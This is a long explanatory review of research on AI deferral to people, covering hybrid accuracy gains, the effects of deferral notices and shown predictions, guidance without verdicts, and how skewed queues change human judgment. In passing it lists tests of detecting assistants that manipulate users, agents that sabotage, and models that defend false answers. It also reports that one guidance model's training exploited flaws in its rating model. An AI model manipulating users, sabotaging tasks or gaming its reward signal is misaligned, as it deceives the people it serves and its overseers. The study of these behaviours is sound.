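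The predictions allowed people's beliefs and effort to change with the probability they were given, but not with whether other statements were automated. The predictions were accurate, which suggests that automation had little additional effect on how well people judged the statements left to them. However, total accuracy in the automated designs includes the model's own decisions, so an error in predicted human accuracy would look smaller there. Participants also judged only eight statements under each design, which gave them little time to become bored or careless.

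### Cases that are hard for people too

People can gain a lot from selection only if they are good at some of the cases the model handles poorly. Participants in Hemmer and colleagues' experiment were good at some of these cases, but their task was recognising everyday objects in noisy images. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) looked for the same advantage in a much wider range of work in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*.

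The researchers collected 1,886 questions from nine existing sets and gave them to GPT-5-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models from 2025. The model answered each question 20 times and rated its confidence each time. The researchers used its most common answer and the average confidence of the responses that gave that answer. They also collected three to five answers per question from a pool of 420 people experienced in evaluating AI, who could search the web and use AI tools as long as they did not rely on AI alone.

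One set of factual questions was too easy to be useful, because the model got 98.3% right. The table shows accuracy on the test questions from the other eight sets, using the majority answer where several people answered the same question.

| Task | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Finding facts (FACTS Search) | 69.4% | 86.7% |
| Understanding long texts (QuALITY) | 61.1% | 80.6% |
| Reasoning puzzles and similar tasks (BIG-Bench) | 29.7% | 61.6% |
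| Expert-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 44.3% | 68.2% |
| Very difficult academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 12.5% | 19.3% |
| Spotting an assistant that manipulates a user (Hidden Agenda) | 83.3% | 81.7% |
| Spotting sabotage by an AI agent (SHADE-Arena) | 42.2% | 57.8% |
| Spotting an assistant that defends false answers (Web of Lies) | 73.3% | 81.7% |
| All 952 test questions | 49.9% | 68.9% |

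The simplest policy deferred questions when the model's confidence was below a threshold. Xu and colleagues calibrated the model's scores and chose the thresholds using a separate 40% of the questions. This policy raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.2%, a gain of three correct answers, all on fact-finding questions.

Two other policies also took people's confidence into account and reached 69.3%, which is one more correct answer. An organisation couldn't use them to save work in the same way, because people would have to answer a question before the system could use their confidence. The study was much too small to detect differences of this size. The researchers estimated that it had only about a 5% chance of detecting a gain of 0.4 points.

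The gain was small partly because people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions. A policy that gave people exactly these questions would have reached about 78% accuracy. The model's confidence poorly predicted which questions these were, and on the three deception tasks it separated the model's right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance.

The questions on which the model was least confident are more directly comparable to the deferred images. Xu and colleagues selected the 10% of questions in each set with the lowest model confidence, or 20% for BIG-Bench. On the 122 test questions in this group, the model was right 37.7% of the time and people's majority answer was right 35.2% of the time. Only the majority answer was right on 19 questions, only the model was right on 22, and both were wrong on 57.

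People sometimes did better than the model on questions that were hard for it, but the model did better slightly more often. Individual answers, as opposed to majority votes, were correct 43.5% of the time on questions the model got right and 19.3% of the time on those it got wrong. Many of the questions the model got wrong were difficult for people too.

Help from the model did little to change this. When people saw its two most likely answers with short explanations, their individual accuracy on the low-confidence questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the model's own accuracy. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model had answered correctly. On those it had got wrong, which are the ones a deferral system needs people to do well on, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant.

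Sorting questions by kind may be more promising than sorting them by confidence. The 12 fact-finding questions that only people got right all needed a single simple search, whereas the model did better when it had to combine several facts. In the manipulation task, people noticed social tricks, such as an assistant steering the conversation to obtain someone's email address, while the model noticed technical threats, such as suspicious links. People could turn these patterns into conditional delegation rules. But Xu and colleagues found the patterns by examining errors on these questions, so the rules would need testing on new questions.

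Deferral might look better with different participants. Chemists would presumably do better on chemistry questions than the general participants did. A stronger model would probably make deferral look worse, because it would leave fewer errors for people to correct. The GPQA comparison is also unreliable because the correct answer was always the first option.

### When people are only slightly better

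The gain from deferral is the share of cases deferred multiplied by people's advantage over the model on those cases. This formula can be used to compare the image experiment with the two studies that used language models. The middle row uses Agarwal and colleagues' earlier prediction for GPT-5.6 Sol. The last row shows what would happen if people decided all 122 low-confidence questions.

| | Deferred share | People's advantage on deferred cases | Change in team accuracy |
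|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted images | 17% | 24.5 points | +4.2 points |
| Fact-checking with GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.9% | Less than 3.6 points | Less than +0.5 points |
| Low-confidence questions with GPT-5-mini | 12.8% | −2.5 points | −0.3 points |

When people have only a small advantage over the model, even a slight loss of engagement can make deferral worse than full automation. If people became five points less accurate on the deferred images, the team would still gain about 3.3 points over the model alone. In the fact-checking example, the same drop would more than cancel the predicted gain, making full automation the better choice.

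Deferral also becomes harder to justify once people's time is counted. At the earlier cost of c = 0.05 per deferral, deferring a case is worthwhile only if people are more than five percentage points more accurate on it than the model. An average advantage of less than 3.6 points would not be enough, although deferring some individual statements might still be worthwhile.

People may remain much better than a model at judging some comments, such as a veiled threat that refers to an earlier thread, even if an average doesn't show it. A site with a better model could keep sending such comments to moderators while automating most of the others. But it would need to predict where its moderators are likely to be right, as Hemmer and colleagues' policy did for images.

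## Does it matter what people are told about the deferral?

When a model defers a comment, the site has to decide what the moderator sees. It can add a deferral notice, such as "the model has left this comment to you". It can also show or hide the model's prediction, since there usually is one even when the model's confidence is too low for it to decide. These choices are separate, so a site could give the notice and hide the prediction, or show the prediction without mentioning the deferral.

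Under the fixed-human premise, neither choice should affect how well the moderator judges the comment. In Hemmer and colleagues' experiment, knowing about the deferral made no significant difference to people's accuracy, which fits the premise in that respect, but other experiments have found clear effects.

### Four messages about wildlife photographs

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested every combination of the two choices using photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. Wind and heat often set these cameras off, so about seven in ten photographs contain no animal, and conservation projects need to filter out the empty ones. Distant or camouflaged animals can be hard to spot.

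A model scored each photograph for how likely it was to contain an animal. The policy deferred the roughly 1% of photographs with scores in a middle range. The model was right on 97.8% of the remaining photographs but only 57.7% of the deferred ones.

The researchers chose 80 deferred photographs, half of which the model had classified correctly. They showed all 80 to each of 198 online participants, with 20 photographs under each of four conditions: no message, a deferral notice, the model's prediction, or both the notice and the prediction. Each photograph appeared under every condition for some participants, so differences in difficulty between photographs can't explain the results.

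| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No notice | 58.4% | About 56.5% |
| Deferral notice | 61.9% | About 59% |

The figures for the hidden prediction are published, and the other two were calculated from the averages that Bondi and colleagues report. Guessing would have given about 50% accuracy, so the task was difficult under every condition. On average, the notice raised accuracy by 3.0 percentage points and the prediction lowered it by 2.4 points. Both effects were statistically significant.

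### Why wrong predictions did more harm

Seeing the prediction without a notice made people 5.1 points more accurate on photographs the model had classified correctly and 8.7 points less accurate on those it had classified wrongly. The figures suggest a simpler explanation for this difference than people being more easily persuaded by wrong predictions.

A prediction can only change the answer of someone who would otherwise have disagreed with it. Without any message, about 34% of answers disagreed with the model when it was right and about 51% when it was wrong. The 5.1-point gain therefore means that people gave up about 15% of their disagreements when the model was right (5.1 / 34), and the 8.7-point loss means that they gave up about 17% when it was wrong (8.7 / 51). These rates are similar, so the loss was larger than the gain mainly because people disagreed with the model more often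 when it was wrong.

If people give up the same share of their disagreements whether the model is right or wrong, then on a yes-or-no task

change in accuracy = share of disagreements given up × (model's accuracy − people's accuracy without the prediction)

People gain when they swap a wrong answer for the model's right one and lose when they swap a right answer for the model's wrong one. On the deferred cases, the model's accuracy minus people's accuracy equals the share of cases where only the model is right minus the share where only the person is right.

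A good deferral policy sends people the cases on which they are more accurate than the model, so the formula implies that showing them the model's verdict will make them less accurate on those cases. In the comment example, the moderator was right on 80% of the deferred comments and the model would have been right on 65%. If she adopted the model's verdict in 15% of the cases where they disagreed, her accuracy would fall by about two points, or four or five more errors in 200 comments.

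She could avoid this loss if she knew when to follow the model. In the wildlife experiment, showing participants the model's prediction raised their agreement with it by 11.6 points when they were unsure and by 4.5 points when they were more confident. But the same photographs tended to be difficult for both people and the model, so being unsure was a poor reason to trust the model.

The participants' training may also have encouraged too much trust. They practised on ten photographs with the model's help, and the model was right on nine of them, but it was right on only half of the 80 test photographs. Moderators could make the same mistake if they know a model is very accurate overall and assume it is equally accurate on the comments it defers.

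The choice of photographs made showing the prediction look somewhat more harmful than it would be in use. If people responded the same way to the full set of deferred photographs, on which the model was right 57.7% of the time, showing the prediction would lower accuracy by about 0.7 points instead of 1.8. It would raise accuracy if the model was right on more than about 63% of the deferred photographs.

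### Did the notice make people concentrate?

Bondi and colleagues suggest that the notice led people to expect a difficult photograph and concentrate harder. This is plausible, but they did not record how long people spent on each photograph, and they recommend measuring this in future work.

The notice seems to have helped mainly on photographs that the model classified correctly. On photographs that the model got wrong, people did worse than chance when they saw its prediction without a notice, and performed at about chance level in every other condition. Extra attention may not help much if an animal is too well hidden for anyone to see.

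The difference could also come from how participants treated the unmarked photographs. Each participant saw some photographs with a notice and others without, and Bondi and colleagues did not tell them that the model had deferred every photograph. Participants may have assumed that the unmarked photographs were easier and paid less attention to them. Part of the 3.5-point gap between the notice alone and no message could then reflect worse performance on unmarked photographs rather than better performance on marked ones.

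This would help explain why the notice mattered here but not in Hemmer and colleagues' experiment, where people who knew about the deferral and people who did not were in separate groups. It also matters for a real site, because if a moderator sees only deferred comments, they could all carry the same notice, which would not help her decide where to direct her attention. Comparing separate groups with and without the notice, and recording how long people spend on each case, would show whether a notice increases total effort or only shifts it from some cases to others.

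Even a real gain would have little effect on the whole system at this deferral rate. Bondi and colleagues estimate that people would review about 1,000 of 109,000 photographs a month. A 3.5-point improvement would correct about 35 more photographs, raising overall accuracy by roughly 0.03 points. A site that defers a fifth of its comments would gain 0.7 points from the same improvement.

Bondi and colleagues doubt that their specific results will hold for other data, uses or levels of expertise. They gave the same survey to two experts who work with the Serengeti photographs. The notice helped both, but its interaction with the prediction was slightly different.

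### When a model withholds part of its advice

A deferral notice had a less encouraging effect on hospital clinicians. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) recruited 259 clinicians from nine US states to decide how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure. Its three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), which can occur in any combination. Each has its own standard treatment, so clinicians made three treatment decisions per patient.

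A model scored each patient from 0 to 100 for each of the three conditions, and a score of 50 or more indicated that the condition was present. The model gave advice but did not decide treatment, so this was not a divided queue. But it could withhold its score for one condition and show the message "the model defers to you" while showing its scores for the others.

Each clinician judged nine cases based on real patients, the first three without AI. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw every AI score, while 134 saw a deferral notice in place of the scores that the researchers had chosen to withhold. Three of the six cases had at least one such score. The table covers only decisions about the conditions for which the second group saw a notice.

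| | Without AI | Mostly wrong scores shown | Scores withheld, with a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Treatments given when not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the wrong scores recovered some of the lost accuracy, and the remaining difference between 55% and 62% was not statistically significant. Unneeded treatments returned to about their original level, but missed treatments remained significantly above theirs, at 42% compared with 31%. Clinicians who saw the notice missed about as many treatments as those who saw the wrong scores. Jabbour and colleagues point out that missing a treatment may be more harmful than giving an unnecessary one in this condition.

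One possible reason is that clinicians took the notice as a sign that the patient did not have the condition. Before they could continue, they had to confirm that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" when it defers, but they may not have kept this in mind. Or the scores still on the screen may have drawn attention to the other conditions. A clinician who sees a high score for heart failure and a blank for pneumonia might settle on heart failure and stop looking.

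The experiment can't separate these explanations because no group saw the remaining scores without a notice. All participants also did the cases without AI first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison with those cases.

Clinicians also seem to have become worse at telling which patients needed treatment. A simple reluctance to treat should have reduced unneeded treatments below the original 40%, but the rate was 41%. This inference is uncertain because the confidence interval for the 41% runs from 19% to 68%. In their diagnoses, as opposed to their treatments, clinicians made slightly fewer false-positive errors with the notice than without AI.

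Clinicians also rated the cases as slightly harder with the notice (1.27 on average) than without AI (1.17). This fits the first part of Bondi and colleagues' explanation, that a notice makes people expect difficulty. But the clinicians were no more accurate with the notice than without AI.

### Who reacted to the notice

The effects differed between groups of clinicians. The table shows treatment accuracy and, in the last two columns, the share of needed treatments that clinicians missed.

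| Group | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with wrong scores | Accuracy with notice | Missed without AI | Missed with notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 62% | 52% | 54% | 32% | 43% |
| Physician assistants and nurse practitioners | 66% | 48% | 61% | 31% | 41% |
| Had used decision-support tools | 61% | 52% | 61% | 35% | 37% |
| Had not used them | 64% | 52% | 55% | 30% | 43% |

Physician assistants and nurse practitioners lost the most accuracy when they saw wrong scores and recovered most of it when the model withheld those scores, while physicians recovered little. Both groups' rates of missed treatments were about ten percentage points higher with the deferral notice than without AI.

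The results are more hopeful for clinicians who had used decision-support tools, because they barely changed how many treatments they missed. This is weak evidence that training would solve the problem, because Jabbour and colleagues did not test the differences between groups for statistical significance, and only 78 clinicians had this experience. These clinicians were also older and more likely to be male and to be physicians than the others. The survey question covered any clinical decision-support tool, so some of them may never have worked with a model that defers.

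The figures also depend on a method of withholding predictions that no hospital could use. Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses to find the model's errors, then added a few correct predictions to make the selection imperfect. About 11% of the withheld predictions were right. A working system would have to estimate which predictions were wrong, so it would show some wrong ones and withhold more correct ones, and would probably prevent less harm. The design is still useful for studying how people react to a notice, because it separates their reaction from how well the system selects predictions to withhold.

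### Showing a probability instead of a verdict

Based on their fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues recommend showing people the model's probability on the statements it leaves to them. Bondi and colleagues' results instead favour hiding the prediction on uncertain cases like these.

Agarwal and colleagues based their advice on how people's accuracy changed with the probability they saw on screen. Accuracy was about 62% on statements that the model rated as even odds, about 67% when the probability shown was 33%, and about 69% when it was 69%. Suppose half of the deferred statements have a probability of 33% and the other half 69%. People will be right on about 68% of them if they see each statement's own probability, compared with about 62% if they see only the average, 51%.

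Showing the probabilities helps in this example because the accuracy curve is convex, meaning that accuracy is higher at the two ends than in the middle. Agarwal and colleagues found that the whole curve was approximately convex, so they recommend full disclosure. But most of the uncertain statements lie between the ends, where the curve is fairly flat, so disclosure added only the statistically insignificant 0.2 points mentioned earlier.

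Disclosure could still do harm if it made people stop checking statements themselves. Agarwal and colleagues measured people's effort in the designs where they judged every statement. The table shows how that effort changed when people could see the model's probability.

| Model's probability that the statement is true | Time per statement | Used an outside source | Clicked the search link |
|---|---|---|---|
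| Below 25% | −4.4 seconds | −7.4 points | −3.9 points |
| 25% to 75% | −1.0 seconds | −2.9 points | −1.9 points |
| Above 75% | −7.0 seconds | −10.6 points | −8.0 points |

People reduced their effort mostly on statements where the model was confident, and most of those would be automated if the queue were divided. They reduced their effort little on statements where the model was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues also estimated how accurate people would have been using only their own information, and found almost no change on the uncertain statements.

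They note that hiding some probabilities would be better if effort fell more sharply. They cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which people put in nearly 40% less effort when given more precise AI predictions. The right choice therefore depends on how people respond in a particular job, which an organisation can measure before deciding what to show.

The case for disclosure is weaker if the organisation also considers people's time. Averaged over all statements, including automated ones, people spent about 20 seconds per statement in the design that showed the probability and about 16 seconds in the design that hid it. The second design saved time mainly because the model decided a slightly wider range of statements. It seems the better choice because it required a fifth less work for almost the same accuracy.

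Showing AI predictions may do even less for professionals. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because they gave the predictions too little weight. If the person's information and the AI's are independent, each should have a weight of 1. An earlier version of the study estimated that radiologists gave the AI a weight of 0.26 and themselves 0.87. Participants in the fact-checking experiment gave the AI 0.8 and themselves 1.6. The fact-checking paper suggests that professionals may understand their own ability but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more willing to take advice.

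### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments differ in several ways that could explain their conflicting results.

| | Wildlife photographs | Respiratory failure | Fact-checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the decisions | Online participants | Clinicians | Online participants |
| What a shown prediction looked like | A verdict: animal or no animal | A score from 0 to 100 | A probability matched to real frequencies |
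| How often it was right on the cases compared | 50% | About 11% | Between about 50% and 69%, depending on the probability shown |
| What else people could use | Only the photograph | Patient records and the model's other scores | Web searches |

Whether showing the prediction does harm probably depends most on its form. A label such as "no animal present" looks the same whether the model is almost certain or close to guessing. A probability of 50% gives people no reason to lean either way, and one of 65% supports only a mild preference. People who see probabilities can therefore follow the model more when it is more likely to be right, which violates the assumption behind the persuasion formula.

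Showing people a number helps only if it is accurate for the cases they see. The clinicians saw scores from 0 to 100, but the researchers had selected scores that were mostly wrong, so following them was bound to do harm. A site that wants to show its moderators probabilities should check them on deferred comments, because probabilities that look accurate over the whole queue could still be wrong on the small share that the model defers.

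Feedback may also have helped the fact-checkers. They saw the correct answer after every statement, so they could learn how far to trust the model. They could also rely on web searches, while someone looking at a blurry photograph has few ways to check the model's answer.

The effects of the notice are harder to compare. Each photograph required only one answer, so a notice could not draw attention to another of the model's answers. A comment queue with a single keep-or-remove decision is similar, but a site whose model checks separately for threats, hate speech and spam would be closer to the hospital experiment. If the screen shows a high score for spam and a notice beside "threat", the moderator might remove the comment as spam and miss the threat.

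Jabbour and colleagues also looked at missed and unneeded treatments separately, while the wildlife results combine both errors into one accuracy figure. A notice could have made people miss more animals and still raised accuracy by preventing more false sightings. That trade-off might be acceptable when sorting photographs but not when looking for threats.

A more informative notice might prevent people from reading a deferral as a "no". In the fact-checking design that hid individual probabilities, people still saw that 57% of the deferred statements were true. A site could tell its moderator that, for example, 40% of deferred comments turn out to be abusive. This would give her an accurate starting point without pushing her towards a verdict on any one comment. None of these experiments compared such a message with a plain deferral notice.

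### Guidance without a verdict

Banerjee, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Guide Human Decision Makers with Vision-Language Models*, make two objections to deferral in high-stakes work such as medical diagnosis. They argue that experts may accept the model's decisions too readily because of anchoring, the tendency to stick with an initial impression, and that this undermines human oversight. They also object that deferral leaves experts without help on the cases the model defers, which are typically the hardest.

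The first objection applies when experts review the model's decisions. In the comment example, the moderator never sees the comments the model handles, so she can't anchor on its decisions about them. Oversight of those decisions depends on the audits described earlier.

The second objection is stronger when a policy defers every case the model is uncertain about. A policy that also predicts human errors can defer cases that people find fairly easy, as in Hemmer and colleagues' experiment. Bondi and colleagues found that people did better when they were told only that the model had deferred than when they were also given its verdict. This shows that some help is worse than none, but a model can offer help other than a verdict.

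Banerjee and colleagues propose learning to guide, in which the model describes features that should help a person decide, and the person makes every decision. For a chest X-ray, the guidance might describe an unusually dense area in one lung without naming a disease. This gives up the main benefit of deferral, which is that people have fewer cases to decide. The researchers accept that their approach is more mentally demanding but consider it safer where mistakes have very serious consequences.

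Their method, SLOG, trains a model to write useful guidance in three steps:

- A model learns to write descriptions of X-rays from existing medical reports.
- A second model learns to predict how good a person's diagnoses will be after reading a description. It needs only a limited number of rated decisions for this.
- Further training adjusts the first model so that its descriptions receive better ratings from the second, while keeping them close to real reports.

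The 2024 test used another machine-learning model in place of a doctor. The F1 score of this stand-in's diagnoses was 26.2 out of 100 with ordinary further training and 27.4 with SLOG. The second model's score for the descriptions rose from 0.31 to 4.26. The predicted quality of decisions therefore rose a lot while their actual quality rose only a little, which suggests that the training partly exploited flaws in the second model. The test did not compare guidance with deferral or with an unaided doctor, so it can't show whether the second objection is right.

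Keeping a verdict out of the guidance is also difficult. SLOG rewards text that leads the reader to the correct diagnosis, and the easiest way to do that may be to state the diagnosis. In one example from Banerjee and colleagues, some of the generated text matches the part of the original report where the doctor gave an opinion on the diagnosis. If that opinion is wrong, a reader could anchor on it as they would on an ordinary prediction.

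A later method, described in *Hybrid Decision Making via Conformal VLM-generated Guidance* (Banerjee, Sayin and colleagues, 2026), is meant to reduce anchoring. One model flags diagnoses that may be present, then a second model writes arguments for and against each. The person sees these arguments along with the X-ray and decides.

Two language models stood in for doctors in the tests. Adding the arguments to the flagged diagnoses raised the F1 score over all diagnoses from 47.1 to 50.8 for one model and from 42.3 to 48.9 for the other. When every diagnosis counted equally, however common it was, both gains were less than one point.

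The first stage still makes decisions on its own, because it treats every unflagged diagnosis as absent and the simulated doctors could not reconsider these. The researchers chose a setting that allows it to miss up to 45% of a patient's conditions on average, and it missed about 43% in the test. With a much lower limit, it would have flagged almost 12 of the 14 possible diagnoses per X-ray instead of about seven. At the chosen setting, a doctor would get balanced arguments about the flagged diagnoses but none about many of the conditions the patient had.

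Arguments against a diagnosis could also lead people to dismiss real conditions. The first stage flagged eight of the nine collapsed lungs in the test, and both simulated doctors then rejected all eight after reading the arguments. Nine cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the simulated doctors may have been bad at recognising this condition. Still, clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment also missed more treatments under an arrangement meant to reduce anchoring. For this reason, tests with real doctors should count missed conditions separately.

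Guidance can also be combined with deferral, so that people get help only on the cases they have to decide. Strong, Men and Noble (2024), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, built such a system for reading medical reports. A language model makes the decision when it is confident, and otherwise passes the report to a person with its best reason for and against a diagnosis. In an example about a spinal scan, the reason for is that the report describes a compressed nerve, and the reason against is that the report never names the disorder.

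Strong and colleagues say a pilot study showed that the system is effective. But the guidance includes a conclusion and a probability (60% in the spinal example) as well as reasons, so even if people do better with it, the reasons may not be what helped. A clearer test would give separate groups the same deferred cases with a notice alone, a probability, reasons but no verdict, or both reasons and a probability.

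The radiology experiment offers some support for giving people information instead of verdicts. AI predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, but contextual information that the AI did not have did. Similarly, when a model defers a possibly threatening comment that refers to an earlier thread, a comment site could easily show that thread beside the comment, so that a moderator who had never seen the thread could judge the comment too.

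## Does the mix of deferred cases change how people judge them?

The mix of comments in a moderator's queue can differ greatly from the mix on the whole site, because the policy sends her the comments that are hard for the model. *Too Much of the Same* examined how lopsided such queues can become and tested how accurately people judge them. People were about ten percentage points less accurate in lopsided queues than in a balanced one, even though everyone judged images from the same collection.

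### How one class comes to fill the queue

Models tend to be less confident about classes that were rare in their training data. Suppose only 3% of the comments in a model's training data were threats. The data would include few ways of wording a threat, so the model might give a new threat only a 40% chance of being one, while giving a typical harmless comment a 1% chance. With a confidence threshold of 80%, the model decides the harmless comment and defers the threat.

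The researchers tested three methods described earlier: selective prediction, Raghu and colleagues' comparison of predicted errors, and the joint training method from 2023. The rare class made up 3.2% of the training images in one set of chest X-rays. When the methods deferred about 10% of all X-rays, they deferred 38% to 48% of those in the rare class.

If the test images had the same mix as the training images, the rare class would still be a minority of the queue. About 32 of every 1,000 X-rays would be from the rare class. The methods would defer 100 of the 1,000, including 12 to 16 from the rare class, so the queue would be less lopsided than the full set. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) point out in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* that something similar already happens in hospital laboratories. An automatic analyser often screens blood cells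 first, so abnormal cells make up a larger share of what the technologist sees than of what the analyser screens.

A queue can become much more lopsided when a class is rare in training but common in use. The researchers created this situation in three other datasets by removing examples of one class from the training data. The table shows that class's share of the deferred cases before and after the removal, with about 10% of cases deferred both times.

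| | Selective prediction | Comparing predicted errors | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech tweets (three classes) | 47% to 92% | 50% to 90% | 47% to 93% |
| Galaxy images (two classes) | 53% to 91% | 46% to 67% | 51% to 90% |
| Small everyday images (ten classes) | 7% to 27% | 7% to 33% | 6% to 30% |

Comparing predicted errors produced a less lopsided queue for the galaxies, but not for the other two datasets. So taking human errors into account doesn't reliably prevent lopsided queues. A comment site might end up with one if it trained its model on mostly friendly discussion and then became the target of a harassment campaign.

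An unbalanced queue of deferred cases can still be the right one if the model is bad at recognising threats and moderators are good at it, unless the imbalance makes the moderators less accurate.

### Judging galaxies in three different mixes

To test this, the researchers asked 226 online participants to classify 150 galaxy images as smooth or non-smooth. Non-smooth galaxies have visible structure, such as spiral arms. The instructions explained that an AI model had left these images to a person, but did not mention the mix. Participants saw six examples of each class and practised on four images. They never learned whether their answers were right.

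The first group received 75 images of each class. The second received 135 smooth galaxies and 15 non-smooth ones, and the third received the reverse. All the images came from the same two pools of 135, so differences in image difficulty can't explain why the groups' accuracy on a class differed. The two approximate figures in the table are calculated from the groups' overall accuracy.

| | Balanced | Mostly smooth | Mostly non-smooth |
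|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on smooth galaxies | 72% | 62% | 79% |
| Accuracy on non-smooth galaxies | About 78% | 86% | About 65% |
| Accuracy on all 150 images | 75% | 65% | 66% |

People did worst on whichever class was common, and the common class largely determines overall accuracy. For the mostly smooth queue,

(0.9 × 62%) + (0.1 × 86%) = 64.4%

which matches the reported 65% apart from rounding. Under the fixed-human premise, people would have kept the accuracy they had on each class in the balanced queue. They would then have scored 72.6% in the mostly smooth queue and 77.4% in the mostly non-smooth one. The premise therefore overestimates their accuracy by about 8 and 11 points.

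The study's main statistical test nevertheless found no significant effect of the mix on accuracy (p = 0.735). That test gives the two classes equal weight, and the average of 62% and 86% is 74%, almost the same as in the balanced group, because people's gains on the rare class offset their losses on the common one. The effect of the mix differed significantly between the classes (interaction p < 0.001). When the researchers left class out of the analysis, the mix did have a significant effect (p = 0.007). This last result matters more to an organisation, because it reflects errors across the mix of cases actually in its queue.

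Accuracy did not change significantly between the first, second and third sets of 50 images. Growing tiredness is therefore unlikely to explain the results.

The participants do not seem to have become much worse at telling the two classes apart either. Psychologists separate this ability, called sensitivity, from the criterion, which is how much evidence a person needs before giving a particular answer. A standard measure of sensitivity is

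d′ = z(share of smooth galaxies called smooth) − z(share of non-smooth galaxies called smooth)

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The group averages give a d′ of about 1.4 for both the balanced and the mostly smooth queue, and about 1.2 for the mostly non-smooth one. This is a rough calculation, but it suggests that most of the change was in the criterion. People in the mostly smooth group needed a galaxy to look smoother before they would call it smooth.

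As a result, their answers were split much more evenly between smooth and non-smooth than the galaxies in the queue were. On average, they called about 86 galaxies smooth and 64 non-smooth, although only 15 were non-smooth. Of those 64 "non-smooth" answers, 13 were right.

### Two explanations with opposite predictions

The researchers considered two known effects that might make people less accurate in a lopsided queue. One is the prevalence effect, people's tendency to miss rare things more often than common ones. In the original experiments by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and others, people missed 7% of targets when 50% of searches contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. In later work with simulated airport X-rays, people missed many more guns and knives when these were rare. Trained airport screeners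 show the effect too, as Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) note in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the effect among breast-screening radiologists. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work, where about 1% of cases then showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half showed cancer, and missed only 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed. The two settings differed in other ways, but a comparison under identical conditions would be impractical because radiologists would notice if half of their ordinary patients had cancer.

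The mix of cases mostly changes people's criterion, or how readily they report a target. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one (g = −1.80), while their ability to tell targets from non-targets (sensitivity) did not reliably change. The true shift in criterion may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest shifts.

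The test-taker's effect comes from research on multiple-choice exams, where a student who has answered "B" four times in a row may doubt a fifth "B" because the run doesn't look random. The evidence that this lowers marks is mixed. In *Do streaks matter in multiple-choice tests?*, Kiss and Selei gave some students tests with long runs of the same correct answer. These students did not consistently score lower, but within a run they were more likely to switch to a wrong answer.

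When most galaxies in a queue are smooth, the prevalence effect should make people miss the non-smooth ones, whereas the test-taker's effect should make them call too many smooth galaxies non-smooth. The results fit the test-taker's effect, and when most galaxies were non-smooth, people called too many of them smooth.

### Do long runs of one answer cause the errors?

The researchers looked for more direct evidence by analysing only the images on which participants gave a different answer from the one before. In both lopsided groups, these switches were less likely to be right when they followed longer runs of identical answers. The balanced group showed no such decline. The researchers call this analysis exploratory and don't consider it conclusive.

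The link between long runs and wrong switches is weaker evidence than it looks, because it could appear even if people paid no attention to runs. In the mostly smooth group, about 98% of "smooth" answers were right, compared with 20% of "non-smooth" answers. Long runs were usually runs of "smooth", so a switch after one was usually to "non-smooth", and usually wrong.

A participant who had the group's average accuracy on each class and ignored all earlier answers would be right on about 64% of switches after a single answer and about 43% after a run of five. In the balanced group, the two answers were about equally reliable, so the accuracy of switches would hardly decline.

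The experiment gives good evidence that people made more errors on the common class, but not that runs of identical answers caused them. A better test would compare switches in one direction only, or check whether people are more likely to misjudge the same image after a long run than after a short one.

### Feedback can reverse the direction

People might balance their answers without reacting to any particular run of cases. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. When blue dots became rare, people started calling more of the purplish dots blue. Similarly, people judged more neutral faces to be threatening when threatening faces became rare.

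Lyu and colleagues found that how the mix affects people's judgments depends on feedback. They repeated the dot experiment, reducing the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. Without feedback, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue. When people learned after every dot whether they had been right, they called fewer of the ambiguous dots blue, as the prevalence effect predicts.

Their explanation is that people without feedback can only track how often they give each answer. Someone who keeps answering "not blue" may worry about being too strict and relax their standard. With feedback, the same person sees that most of their errors are false alarms and becomes stricter. The galaxy study gave no feedback, so this could explain its results without the test-taker's effect.

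Studies with medical images found a weaker version of this pattern. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, analysed several hundred people's decisions about skin lesions. With feedback, people missed more cancers when 20% of the images showed cancer than when half did. Without feedback, their criterion moved slightly the other way, but not significantly. In the blood-cell study by Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, both novices and laboratory professionals became less willing to report cells as abnormal when abnormal cells became rarer, but only with feedback.

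Radiologists rarely get immediate feedback, yet those in the mammography study missed many cancers. They already knew that cancer is rare in screening, and knowing this can have much the same effect as feedback.

| What people know | Likely change when a class becomes rare |
|---|---|
| Whether each answer was right | They miss more of the rare class |
| That the class is rare | They often miss more of the rare class |
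| Neither | Little change, or they mistake more of the common class for the rare one |

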